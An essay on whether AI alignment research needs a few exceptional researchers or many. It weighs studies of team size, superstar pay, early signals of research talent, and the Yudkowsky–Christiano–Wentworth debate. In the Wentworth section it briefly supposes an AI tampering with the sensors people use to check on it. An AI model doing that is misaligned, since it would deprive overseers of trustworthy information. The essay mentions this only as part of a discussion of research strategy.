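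Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, reply that the new index scores improvements as breakthroughs. (Wu also led the 2019 study.) Their main example is a Nobel Prize-winning paper that reported making an unusual state of matter, a Bose–Einstein condensate, in sodium soon after another group had made one in rubidium. It scores −0.55 on the original index and +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers with negative scores on the original index, 106 have positive scores on the new one. This happens because a paper always gets a positive score against any reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper has. A famous paper with many obscure references will therefore look disruptive even if it mainly extends one famous predecessor.

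This seems to be a serious flaw in an average that gives every reference equal weight. Huang and Xie also define an average that weights references by their citations, but they don't use it for their main results. Weighting would make a big difference to the sodium paper. Lin and colleagues give approximate citation counts for four of its twelve references, and for those four the plain average is about +0.31 while the weighted average is about −0.34.

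Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists and found that those by teams were still more likely than those by single authors to fall in the bottom 5% on the original index. This supports the claim that large teams produce more work that strongly extends earlier ideas, but it does not establish that small teams produce more of the most disruptive work, because that would require comparing the top 5%. The two groups disagree about whether the original index varies systematically with the number of references.

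Funders should therefore be cautious about favouring small teams because of this index. Even if the 2019 result is right, it concerns the size of teams, and a field of 1,000 researchers can work in 300 small teams, so someone who values disruptive work could accept the result and still want the field to grow.

### Why large pay gaps do not prove large gaps in ability

*The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimates that superstars at leading companies earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, and perhaps over 100 times as much as an average postdoctoral researcher. It argues that such gaps could arise even if the superstars were only slightly better. If so, their pay alone does not show that a larger number of other researchers could not replace them.

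The argument builds on the economist Sherwin Rosen's account of superstar pay. In his account, superstar pay requires that one person's work can reach a large market and that quantity cannot easily make up for quality. Sprinting meets both conditions because billions of people can watch the same race and two slower runners cannot combine their times. An AI researcher's improvement to a model can likewise reach every user at once. If a company spends $1 billion a year on experiments that one researcher selects, and her choices make the experiments 5% more useful than a colleague's would, she is worth $50 million a year more than the colleague.

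Epoch AI thinks the condition about quantity holds because computing power limits how many experiments a company can run. Suppose a company can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar learns something from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Adding more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they all learn from the same two experiments.

The example depends heavily on that overlap. If each very good researcher had an independent 20% chance of learning something from each experiment, two of them would average 3.6 distinct insights between them, more than the superstar's three. They would still match the superstar if each had two insights and they shared one. The superstar is irreplaceable only if the others think so much alike that they all miss the same thing. An employer could reduce this overlap by hiring people with different backgrounds.

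Epoch AI also cites a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which researchers search for ideas like people picking apples from a tree. They find new ideas at a rate proportional to the number left, so each additional researcher of the same quality adds less. If each finds 10% of the remaining ideas, ten researchers find 65% of the total and the next ten only another 23%. But a researcher who finds 15% of the remaining ideas is always worth about one and a half who find 10%, however many others there are, because ln 0.85/ln 0.90 is 1.54. The returns to adding researchers can therefore fall steeply even when more researchers can fully substitute for better ones.

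A firm limit on experiments increases the value of choosing the right people to run them. If the field of 1,000 researchers with a spread of 1 had computing power for only ten of them, the best ten would together produce about 150 times the median researcher's output, while ten chosen at random would produce about 16 times. If everyone had enough computing power, the best ten would contribute only 9% of the total. How much exceptional people matter may therefore depend on how much computing power is available for experiments as well as on the people.

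Epoch AI acknowledges that it has no good way to quantify researcher quality, so its argument does not show that differences in quality are small. It also gives other reasons for high pay: researchers may know about a competitor's expensive experiments or be good at managing teams, and companies in a race may pay far more for a small lead than it is worth to society. A $30 million salary is therefore weak evidence that a researcher does the work of 100 postdocs.

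### A team of 100 or a company of 1,000

In his 2024 interview, Amodei defended the slogan that "talent density beats talent mass". He compared a company of 100 very smart, motivated people who share its mission with a company of 200 such people and 800 random employees of large technology companies. He granted that the larger company has more talent, but he expected it to be slower, because people who do not fully trust each other need more rules and processes, and managers have to settle political disputes. In the smaller company, he argued, everyone is inspired by seeing how talented and dedicated their colleagues are.

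If contributions add up and there is no friction, the larger company produces more. If a strong person produces ten times as much as one of the others, the small company produces 1,000 units and the large one 2,800, so friction would have to destroy 64% of the large company's output to make them equal. If a strong person produces 50 times as much, the required loss falls to 54%, but it can't fall below half while the large company has twice as many strong people. The large company also has an advantage under the best-only rule, because the best of 200 strong people will typically be about 27% better than the best of 100 if the spread among them is 1.

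Losses of more than half are conceivable. If every employee had to spend about 1.6 minutes of a 40-hour week on each colleague, the two companies would be equal at the ten-to-one ratio, and the large company's staff would spend two thirds of their time on each other. But in practice, most people in a company of 1,000 never need to speak to most of the others.

The small company does best when work consists of a series of steps that must all be done well. If the large company formed teams of five at random, only about one in 3,000 would have only strong people. But if it could identify its 200 strong people and put them together, it would have forty such teams, compared with the small company's twenty. Amodei's conclusion therefore depends on the large company being unable to separate its best people from the rest, or on the rest harming the culture even from another department. He supports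 it with his experience as a manager but gives no measurements. He did act on this view, since he says Anthropic deliberately slowed its hiring as it approached 1,000 employees.

The comparison is also harder to apply to a research field than to a company. In Amodei's example, the 800 weaker people slow down the 200 strong ones because they all work for the same employer and share its processes and politics. If the 800 worked at universities and other organisations, they could publish useful results without slowing down anyone at Anthropic. They could still do harm by competing for the same grants or experienced supervisors, but then money or supervision would limit growth, and a field can try to increase both.

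## Whether exceptional researchers can be recognised in advance

A funder who wants to pay only for the best researchers has to choose them before they do the work. This requires differences between researchers that can be seen in advance, but nearly all the evidence on unequal output comes from work already done. If nobody could predict who would do well, a funder who hired ten people out of 1,000 could expect only average researchers, however heavy the tail.

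### Daniel and Todd's review

*How much does performance differ between people?* (Daniel and Todd, 2021), the full version of the review that 80,000 Hours summarised, examines how unequal performance is and then how predictable it is.

The share held by the top 1% varies widely between fields. Among authors who spent at least six weeks on the New York Times fiction bestseller list, the top 1% account for 46% of all the weeks. The top 1% of earners receive 21% of the world's income. Among physicists with long careers, the top 1% receive about 7% of the citations and write 4.0% of the papers. Among cooks and people in jobs of similar complexity, the top 1% produce 3.7% of the output. The top 1% therefore have almost the same share of physics papers as of cooks' output, even though statisticians would call the first distribution heavy-tailed and the second thin-tailed.

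Daniel and Todd therefore advise against treating "heavy-tailed" as a yes-or-no property. A commenter on the forum where they published the review thought their summary still did so. Every log-normal distribution is heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense, but if its spread is only 0.1, the top 1% hold 1.3% of the total, hardly more than with human height. The commenter, who worked in finance, was used to thinking of the log-normal as thin-tailed, because stock markets make extreme moves more often than it predicts. Daniel replied that he also considered the top share more informative than the mathematical label.

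The objection matters for the review's main positive finding, that scientific performance is heavy-tailed ex ante. That finding rests largely on the Q-model, whose two factors, Q and luck, are both log-normal and so technically heavy-tailed. But the top 1% of scientists by Q hold only 3.1% of the total Q, less than the 3.6% that Daniel and Todd give for their thin-tailed benchmark, the right half of a bell curve. The corresponding share for luck is 8.7%. Describing Q as "heavy-tailed ex ante" would therefore mislead anyone deciding whom to hire.

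The review made Daniel and Todd a little less confident that very heavy ex ante tails are common. One reason is that a trait can predict performance without predicting the extremes. Suppose performance is intelligence multiplied by luck, where intelligence follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and luck is log-normal with a spread of 1.5. The top 1% of performers will produce about a fifth of the total ex post, but luck causes nearly all of this inequality. The most intelligent 1% score about 140 on average, so they can expect to produce only 1.4% of the total.

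They still guess that performance as predicted in advance is often heavy-tailed in complex work. If performance is the product of 100 independent factors and an employer can measure 50 of them, the product of those 50 will also be unequal across candidates. They admit that this guess relies more on general impressions than on the research they reviewed. Studies of ordinary jobs tend to suggest that traits such as intelligence and conscientiousness add up rather than multiply, which would make the tails thinner, though research jobs may be different.

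### The cost of an imperfect signal

How much a funder loses by choosing imperfectly can be worked out if output is log-normal. Let σ be the spread, as before, and suppose the funder ranks candidates by some signal, such as a test score or an interviewer's rating, that also follows a bell curve. Let r be the correlation between the signal and the logarithm of output. The 1% of candidates with the highest signal then produce this share of the total:

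Φ(rσ − 2.33)

Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve, and 2.33 is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the top 1% begins. The product rσ is the average increase in log output for each standard deviation of the signal. The formula comes from weighting each candidate by her output, which shifts the bell curve of signals upwards by rσ without changing its shape. The result is the share of the shifted curve that lies above 2.33.

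| Correlation between signal and log output | Spread 1 | Spread 1.5 | Spread 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (choosing at random) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 1 (perfect foresight) | 9% | 20% | 37% |

With a correlation of 0.5 and a spread of 1, the chosen 1% produce about 3% of the total, compared with 9% for the true top 1%. With a spread of 2, they produce 9%, compared with 37%. Selection is still worthwhile, since the people chosen produce about three times the average in the first case and nine times in the second. But a funder who picked ten people out of 1,000 this way would typically find only one of the true top ten.

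Halving the signal's correlation has exactly the same effect on a recruiter's prospects as halving the spread. In a field with a spread of 2, ten people turn out to have done more than a third of the work. But a recruiter in that field who has a signal with a correlation of 0.5 has the same prospects as a recruiter with perfect foresight in a field with a spread of 1.

It is hard to say what correlation a good recruiter achieves. Daniel and Todd cite an estimate of 0.65 for the correlation between intelligence tests and job performance, but also two meta-analyses of broadly the same data that arrived at 0.51 and 0.22. Those two results differ because the meta-analyses corrected differently for unreliable measurements and for the absence of rejected applicants from the data.

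### Past output as a predictor

A scientist's past output is the most obvious signal. Kwiek and Roszka (2022), in *Once Highly Productive, Forever Highly Productive?*, ranked 2,326 Polish full professors by output within their disciplines at three stages of their careers. Of those in the top fifth as assistant professors, 52.6% were also in the top fifth as associate professors. Of those in the top fifth as associate professors, 50.8% were also in the top fifth as full professors. If past output predicted nothing, both figures would be about 20%. Only 2.3% of the top fifth fell to the bottom fifth after the first promotion, and 5.0% after the second.

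Results are similar in other populations. *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2024) examined about 320,000 late-career scientists in 38 countries and found that half of the top performers stayed at the top, while 1% or fewer moved radically between productivity classes. *Are Scientists Changing their Research Productivity Classes* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2024) mentions a study of French physicists in which 66% of the top quarter stayed there.

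If the logarithms of output at two career stages follow a joint bell curve, the Polish figures imply a correlation of about 0.65 between one stage and the next. This is high, but it predicts who will be in the top 1% less reliably than who will be in the top fifth. Only about 22% of the top 1% at one stage would be in the top 1% at the next. If the logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.17, which fitted the Polish publication data, the top 1% at one stage would produce about 6% of the output at the next, compared with about 12% for those who turned out to be the top 1% at that later stage.

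The sample contains only people who eventually became full professors, which Kwiek and Roszka call a success bias. It leaves out any brilliant assistant professor who lost interest and left research, so past output probably looks like a more reliable guide than it would to someone choosing among young researchers. But the sample also leaves out the least productive people, which would tend to lower the measured correlation.

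Persistence was highest in mathematics, where 69% of the top fifth stayed in that group at the first promotion and 65.5% at the second. In computer science, the figures were 45% and 35%. The top fifth contained fewer than thirty mathematicians and about twenty computer scientists, so a few careers could account for much of the difference between the fields. If the difference is real, it would fit the view that conceptual alignment work depends on a few recognisable people while empirical work does not.

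A longer record makes exceptional researchers easier to recognise in advance. Kwiek and Roszka cite a study of Italian professors in which 55% of top scientists stayed at the top for two consecutive four-year periods and 35% for three. A scientist who had stayed at the top for two periods therefore had roughly a 64% chance of staying there for a third.

Researchers need years to build a record long enough to judge them by. According to Daniel and Todd, estimates of Q from the first six years of a career predict Nobel Prizes better than the h-index does, and much better than the number of papers, which is barely better than chance. But Q depends on citations ten years after publication, so nobody can calculate the six-year estimate until year 16. Among scientists who went on to write more than seventy papers, the h-index predicted from their first twenty was wrong by more than two standard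 deviations in about 40% of cases. Technical AI safety doubled in size between 2022 and 2025, so at least half of the people working in it in 2025 had worked in it for three years or less.

### Mathematical Olympiad scores

An earlier signal would be more useful. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) compared the scores of 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000 with their careers up to 2015. In this contest, secondary-school students on national teams solve six problems for up to 42 points. Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics papers and 4.3% more citations. Scores on the hardest problems were the most informative about later output.

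These percentages compound. The standard deviation of scores was 11 points, so a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 33% more papers and 60% more citations. A perfect score, compared with a score of zero, corresponds to three times as many papers and six times as many citations. These differences are impressive given that the students took the exam decades before some of the research and were already among the best in their countries at mathematics.

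Contestants who narrowly won a medal did no better afterwards than those who narrowly missed one. This suggests that the medals do not cause the later success and that the score reflects something about the person.

Olympiad scores are especially informative about the most famous achievements. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely as someone with a doctorate from one of the top ten mathematics departments to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. (Daniel and Todd quote a factor of about 100, from an earlier version of the paper.) But only about 0.2% of the contestants, roughly nine people, won a Fields Medal. Even if all nine had won gold, more than 97% of the gold medallists would not have won a Fields Medal.

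Olympiad results also miss many of the best mathematicians. According to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Former IMO Contestants Among the 2026 Fields Medalists* (2026), two of that year's four medalists had competed in the Olympiad. A recruiter in 2006 who considered only former contestants would have overlooked the other two.

Talented people also need an opportunity to do research. Agarwal and Gaule found that contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from high-income countries with the same score. They could not establish why, though worse universities and the appeal of better-paid work are plausible reasons. For a field that wants exceptional people, paying for contestants from low-income countries to study may be cheaper than competing for people whom leading universities already want.

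### Grant reviewers

Funders usually rely on experts to review proposals. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared reviewers' scores with later results for more than 130,000 grants from the National Institutes of Health. Among funded projects, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations. Reviewers' scores therefore have some predictive value, but they only weakly separate good projects from excellent ones.

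A 2018 experiment by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues was less encouraging. Forty-three reviewers assessed 25 applications that the same agency had eventually funded, and two reviewers' scores for one application were no more alike than scores for two different applications. All 25 applications were reasonably strong, so the result does not show that reviewers can't recognise a bad one. Bad proposals are much easier to recognise, judging by a Canadian programme that rates inventions for a fee. Daniel and Todd report that none of the inventions with its lowest rating succeeded commercially, compared with 55% of those with its highest.

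The formula makes these signals roughly comparable, because the increase in log output per standard deviation of a signal is an estimate of rσ.

| Signal | Outcome | rσ | Share of the outcome that the top 1% by signal can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' scores for funded grants | Citations | 0.16 | 1.5% |
| Olympiad score | Papers | 0.29 | 2% |
| Olympiad score | Citations | 0.47 | 3% |
| Output at the previous career stage, Polish professors | Papers, weighted by journal | 0.76 | 6% |

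On these estimates, a recruiter who used the best signal in the table would select people who produce about six times the average. That is valuable, but far below the 50-to-one ratio used to illustrate the weak version of the claim. The figures for grants and Olympiads probably understate how useful such signals could be in a wider population, because everyone in those samples had already passed a demanding selection. The ratio would also rise if the value of research grows faster than the number of papers or citations. For example, if value is output to the power 1.5, the last row's share rises from 6% to about 12%.

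However, these signals all predict success in the same field or a closely related one. Alignment recruiters often have to judge people by their work in other fields, and Yudkowsky doubts that paying recognised geniuses from elsewhere would produce great alignment work.

### Admitting many people and choosing later

If early signals are weak, a field can admit more people than it intends to support long-term, watch them work, and then concentrate its support on the best. The table compares this with other ways of choosing ten researchers from 1,000 candidates when the initial signal correlates at 0.5 with log output. The third row assumes that a trial reveals everyone's ability perfectly.

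| Method | Spread 1 | Spread 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten at random | 1% | 1% |
| The ten with the best signal | 3% | 9% |
| The 100 with the best signal, then the ten best of those after a trial | 8% | 27% |
| The ten best, with perfect foresight | 9% | 37% |

The trial more than doubles the chosen group's output in one case and nearly triples it in the other. A heavier tail therefore strengthens the argument for trying out more researchers when nobody can recognise the best ones beforehand. People often draw the opposite conclusion and cite the heavy tail as a reason to recruit very few.

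With a useless signal and a spread of 2, trying out 100 people raises the chosen ten's share from 1% to about 8%. This is a larger proportional improvement than with a signal of 0.5, but a smaller absolute gain, because 100 random candidates include fewer exceptional people than 100 promising ones. A field with poor signals should therefore hold trials and also look for better signals, so that fewer trials are wasted.

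The extra 90 trials raise the combined annual output of the ten chosen researchers by as much as about 70 median researchers produce if the spread is 1, and about 1,300 if it is 2. Over ten years, each extra trial adds about eight years of a median researcher's work in the first case and nearly 150 in the second. Trials also take up mentors' time. If a mentor produces twenty times as much as a median researcher and spends a tenth of a year on each recruit, each trial uses time in which the mentor could have done two years of median work, so the wide intake is worthwhile at either spread.

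But a real trial is noisy. In Sinatra and colleagues' results for physicists, lasting differences between researchers explained 18% of the variation in the impact of a single paper. A trial that produces one paper would therefore correlate with those differences at about 0.43 (the square root of 0.18), even if the mentor could wait ten years to count its citations. If its errors are independent of those in the initial signal, combining the two raises the correlation to about 0.6. At a spread of 1, each extra trial then yields at most 1.5 years of median work, which is less than the time the mentor spends on it. At a spread of 2, it could yield up to about 30 years.

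The value of a wide intake therefore depends on how unequal researchers really are and how much a trial reveals. Five papers would raise the combined correlation to about 0.77, but few programmes could support every newcomer for that long. A mentor may learn more from watching someone choose experiments and react to a failed one than from reading the resulting paper. The calculation also assumes that the 90 people not chosen contribute nothing. If they go on to do useful work without special support, the case for admitting them is stronger.

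Alignment already has programmes of this kind. MATS, one of the largest, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for several months. In 2025 it reported that roughly 80% of its earlier alumni were working on AI safety. This suggests that few places went to people who soon lost interest, but employment is weak evidence of research quality or of the programme's effect. Researchers could learn more by following the applicants whom MATS narrowly rejected as well as those it narrowly accepted, as Bol and colleagues did with Dutch grants. They could also check whether mentors' ratings at the end of the programme predict later research better than the application scores did. If the ratings don't, the programme may still be good training, but it does little to identify exceptional researchers.

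## The case that alignment needs a few exceptional researchers

The people best known for saying that alignment depends on exceptional researchers argue from the nature of the problem and rarely cite counts of papers or citations. They think that the hardest parts of the problem are conceptual, that few people can make progress on them, and that most of the field works on something easier. Each of these claims could be true without the others, and some are reasons to recruit more people.

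### Yudkowsky on money and noise

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on alignment. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, will kill everyone. Points 38 to 41 concern the people who do alignment research.

Scientists usually find out which ideas work by trying them and failing. The case for needing a few exceptional researchers rests on the claim that alignment researchers can't rely on this. Yudkowsky thinks people would solve alignment within a hundred years if they had unlimited attempts, but that the first serious failure with a dangerously capable system would leave nobody alive to try again. On his view, researchers therefore have to recognise the right idea before anyone can test it on such a system.

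He does not think the field can do this. In his view, almost everyone in it works on problems where they can publish a paper, get funding and appear to succeed, and the field has no way to tell such work from real progress. He concludes that a billion dollars of extra funding would mostly produce noise, which would drown out the little progress people were making elsewhere.

Some invented numbers show when this would happen. Suppose a field has 100 projects, five of which make real progress. Readers accept 90% of the good projects as valuable but also 30% of the others, so about 14% of the work they accept is good. New money pays for 900 more projects. If none of these is good, only about 1.5% of the accepted work is good, and a newcomer who reads widely will rarely come across any of it. If the new projects are as good on average as the old ones, the good share of accepted work stays at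 about 14% and the number of good projects rises from five to fifty.

Growth therefore makes good work hard to find only if the newcomers are much worse than existing researchers and readers are bad at filtering out weak work. If readers accepted only 1% of weak projects, 31% of the accepted work would still be good after the worst kind of expansion. Yudkowsky gives reasons for pessimism on both counts but no measurements. Better reviewing would reduce the harm without excluding anyone.

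His next points count against hiring stars as well as hiring in bulk. He does not expect great alignment work from people with brilliant records in other fields, even if they are paid $5 million each. They proved themselves where results quickly showed whether they were right, and they may do less well without that feedback. They also chose fields where others would recognise their genius, which may not have been where humanity most needed it. And the ability to notice fatal problems unprompted is so rare that most geniuses probably lack it, and he does not know how to teach it. His test of a core alignment researcher is whether she could have written his list unprompted, and he believes nobody else had done so.

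He concedes that very talented people have a better chance than a random person, especially if they are in their twenties, interested in the subject and well read in it. But funders who cannot recognise good alignment work cannot learn from experience which of their hires were good, so their choices may stay close to random.

Yudkowsky has slightly more hope for paying anyone who produces good work a large sum afterwards, and handling grants to promising people separately. With a $10 million prize, a researcher who gives herself a 5% chance of winning has expected winnings of $500,000, and the funder does not have to predict who will succeed. Someone still has to judge the finished work, and he says that funders cannot do this without his help.

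Yudkowsky wants many exceptional researchers rather than a handful, and thinks the world has almost none. He considers it a sign of failure that one man in poor health had to write the list. In the worlds he expects to survive, half the people who would have gone into string theory work on alignment instead, and geniuses routinely point out lethal problems.

### Replies to Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), responded about two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that people drift towards tractable research without being picky about which problems it helps with, and that relatively few researchers focus on the technical problems most relevant to human survival. He also agrees that some of the highest-level questions will require careful reasoning because experiments won't settle them in time.

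They disagree about how much researchers can learn beforehand. Even with only one chance at a dangerous system, researchers can learn from safer ones, and Christiano notes that they already had small-scale models of alignment failures to experiment on. If he is right, the field has at least a partial way to recognise progress. He also argues that in almost every field, checking research is much easier than producing it. He makes this point about research by future AI systems, but it would apply to work by human newcomers too. It is less reassuring for conceptual alignment work, where every reader may miss a flaw in an argument.

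Christiano also doubts that Yudkowsky knows how hard the problem is. Society has spent very little effort on alignment, and he thinks MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve, so its failures are weak evidence of what a larger field could do. If each researcher independently had a 1% chance of solving some problem, a team of twelve would fail 89% of the time, while a field of 1,000 would almost certainly succeed. He adds that Yudkowsky tends to reject a line of research because one version of it fails, although later researchers can look for a version that works. This favours having many researchers, since they can try more versions.

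Christiano questions Yudkowsky's list as a test of talent. He thinks it mostly collects points that people had made before, and that others had no particular reason to write it. ARC's report on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when people cannot check its answers, describes at least ten difficulties that he considers as serious as the twenty or so technical ones in the list. About half of them overlap. Another researcher claimed that he, Christiano and two others had already covered every core technical idea in the list between them. If so, Yudkowsky was not the only person who could have written it, though four people is still a small group.

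*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collects eight of the company's researchers' ratings of each of Yudkowsky's points. His claim about noticing the dangers unprompted was among those they rejected most. One called it wild to imagine that only people who had come up with all the arguments themselves could make progress, and said every existing research field is a counterexample. They were divided over whether the field neglects its real problems and whether writing the list is a fair test. On the claim that hiring geniuses will not work, one asked what anyone had tried. The question is fair because Yudkowsky gives plausible reasons but cites no case in which a funder paid such people for several years and got nothing. However, the sample is small and drawn from one company, and the researchers had an interest in defending the kind of work they do.

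Yudkowsky offers his own judgement as the way to recognise good work, so his record matters. Christiano mentions that Yudkowsky wrongly predicted that physicists would turn out to be mistaken about the Higgs boson, and that he expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. The second prediction is more relevant, because there too Yudkowsky gave a few people more weight than an industry. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* thought that Christiano's forecasts had been better, but not by a huge margin, and recalled that Christiano had lost a bet about the Mathematical Olympiad. In 2022 Christiano gave about an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025, and one did. This one result is modest evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, and forecasting AI progress is a different skill from judging alignment research.

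### Wentworth on the pull of easy problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth compares most alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He assumes, without trying to prove it, that they are looking in the wrong place, and blames the field's incentives.

Wentworth's main example follows two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who have computer science degrees from a middling university. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, while Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves into technical governance. Bob has some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Funders can see results more easily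 than they can see value, so the people who remain are mostly those who chose problems that yield results. Wentworth thinks Bob has achieved nothing important, but the same selection would happen even if Bob's problem were the right one.

This kind of selection can be very strong. Suppose 50 newcomers choose a hard problem on which 5% get visible results within one grant period, and 50 choose an easy problem on which 60% do. If funders renew only the grants that produced visible results, about 30 of the 32 or 33 researchers they renew will be working on the easy problem.

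Wentworth describes two further pressures. The head of an AI company who wants both a safety strategy and a lead over competitors will favour whichever expert's ideas seem most compatible with racing ahead. Individual researchers also turn away from hard problems. His third character, Carol, realises that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to manage without trustworthy sensors, sees no way to begin and returns to something easier. She can always justify this afterwards, for example by saying that the easier version will make useful progress or that future AI systems will solve the rest.

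The argument so far doesn't require exceptional people. More patient funding might be enough, since someone with a 5% chance of results in each grant period has a 40% chance over ten periods. Wentworth's case for different people also depends on a claim about skill. He thinks researchers avoid hard problems because they can't see where to start, and that seeing where to start takes roughly the intelligence and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. He says the field has recruited mainly through student clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and that these clubs attract fairly typical science and engineering students. He has tried training people and found no substitute for years of technical study.

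He therefore proposes recruiting physicists, or people with similar skills, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that their colleagues reward progress on the hard problems. He says the participants at ILIAD, a theory conference, already see ways to start.

A physicist's skills are a demanding standard, but many people meet it. American universities alone award roughly 2,000 physics doctorates a year. If one in twenty of those graduates moved into alignment, the field would gain about 100 people a year, compared with the dozen or so who worked on agent foundations in 2025. Wentworth's argument supports a more selective field, but that field could still be large.

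### Whether the easy problems are the wrong ones

Some of Wentworth's factual premises are doubtful. A commenter from MATS replied that undergraduates made up only about 20% of participants in its last four or so programmes, and that about half of those accepted were working professionals. Student groups came sixth among its main sources of applicants. A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* also considered him wrong about these trainees' technical backgrounds. But older recruits may not know as much mathematics as physicists do, and Wentworth doubts that even a doctorate in machine learning provides comparable skill. Comparing what physicists and other recruits achieve after they enter the field would test his claim.

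Another commenter thought the hard parts of alignment call for different abilities, such as inventing new concepts, keeping track of what makes sense without outside help, and staying confused for years. Darwin and Einstein both went years without publishable results on their main questions. Wentworth answered that he had physicists in mind mainly because they know a lot of applied mathematics, which lets them borrow tools from problems they have seen before. He added that people could in principle learn most of this mathematics through self-study. If so, time and motivation may limit the supply of such researchers more than talent does.

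The reviewer who disputed the trainees' backgrounds also argued that much of the work Wentworth criticises is a sensible choice of tractable problems. A problem that matters ten times as much as another is still the worse choice if a researcher is 100 times less likely to make progress on it. This reasoning fails if the easier problem contributes nothing to survival, so the disagreement is about whether the easier work helps at all.

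A similar exchange followed *PSA*, a post that claims almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. Its two authors, who both work on other areas of AI safety, declined to say whether this was good or bad. One reader accepted that current methods might fail during a very rapid increase in AI capabilities, and wanted more investment in methods that would keep working. But the reader still thought it would be "a huge mistake" to conclude that most people's incremental progress does not help.

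In the discussion of Wentworth's post, Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, made the more general point that most work in many fields is poor, often predictably so, and that a few people do good work anyway. If that is normal, the weakness of the average alignment paper does not show that the field has gone wrong. Wentworth replied that he was less concerned about the amount of bad work than about the bad work being the most popular. Gao answered that popularity had been just as misleading in mainstream AI research, where many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and hardly anyone noticed the paper on how performance improves with scale. The comparison is only partly comforting, because larger models eventually showed everyone that the unpopular approach worked, and alignment may not get such clear evidence in time.

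Wentworth then conceded that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, did not fit his description. He said it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as he expected. Interpretability consists largely of experiments on existing models, so this suggests that he objects to at least one kind of empirical work mostly because it would take too long. More people could speed it up to the extent that they can divide the work.

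Some people share most of Wentworth's diagnosis but want a much bigger field. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 post, also complains that barely anyone is working on the core difficulties. But it describes the number of alignment researchers, which it estimates at about 300, as alarmingly low compared with the perhaps 100,000 people working to make AI more capable. Its examples of misdirected effort include abstract theory with little connection to real models, which is close to the work Wentworth wants to encourage.

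### Problems that need a rare insight

Much of this disagreement is about whether ordinary research can solve the problem step by step or whether progress has to wait for a rare insight. If alignment consisted of 1,000 separate tasks that each took a year, 100 competent people would finish it in ten years. An insight can't be scheduled this way. Suppose that an exceptional researcher has a 2% chance of finding it each year and an ordinary one has a 0.01% chance. Ten exceptional researchers then have an 18% chance of finding it in any given year, while 600 ordinary ones have a 6% chance. The ordinary researchers still help, although each is only 1/200 as likely to find it as an exceptional one. If their chance is zero, adding more of them won't help. The strong version of the claim, that alignment can't be solved without exceptional researchers, depends on whether an ordinary researcher's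 chance is zero or just very small, and nobody can measure that for a problem that nobody has solved.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky illustrates the kind of insight he means with an example from neural networks. For decades, most networks used a complicated function called a sigmoid to set how strongly each unit responds to its input, but it worked badly in networks with many layers. It was replaced by a simpler function, the rectified linear unit, which outputs the input or zero, whichever is larger. He thinks alignment probably has similarly simple solutions, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a safe superintelligence in about six months.

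The history of this function is weaker evidence for the importance of rare insight than it first appears. The Japanese computer scientist Kunihiko Fukushima used it in a neural network in 1969, but it became standard only after experiments around 2010 to 2012 showed how well it worked in deep networks. Getting that evidence took better computers and a lot of testing by other people.

Some who emphasise insight add that the best alignment researchers do not "stack". Four of them would not finish the job in a quarter of the time, because each pursues her own direction. This is a good reason to expect slow progress on any one approach, but extra researchers still raise the chance that some approach works. If four researchers each try a different approach, and each approach has an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 34%. Spreading out also guards against choosing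 the wrong problem, since theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are the hard ones. One of Wentworth's critics guessed that persisting with unpromising ideas had held the field back about as much as the attraction of easy problems.

How much insight the field needs depends on how difficult alignment is. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he knows of no particularly compelling argument that AI systems will acquire catastrophically wrong goals by default, but that he finds the arguments suggestive enough to justify a lot of work on prevention. He also described training a model as trying to satisfy perhaps 100 constraints at once, where a change meant to improve safety has unpredictable effects on the others. That sounds much more like a problem for patient engineering than one a single idea would solve.

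### Reaching only the best people

One alignment researcher, who joined the field between 2015 and 2020, wrote on a forum that coming to believe in heavy-tailed impact changed how he recruits. He used to assume that people who were right about AI early, and entrepreneurs who succeeded repeatedly, had been lucky. Once he decided they were skilled, he lost interest in recruiting large numbers of people and hoping something good would come of it. He now aims his outreach at the very best people and avoids watering down his message, because he thinks those who need a softer version seldom think clearly about the subject.

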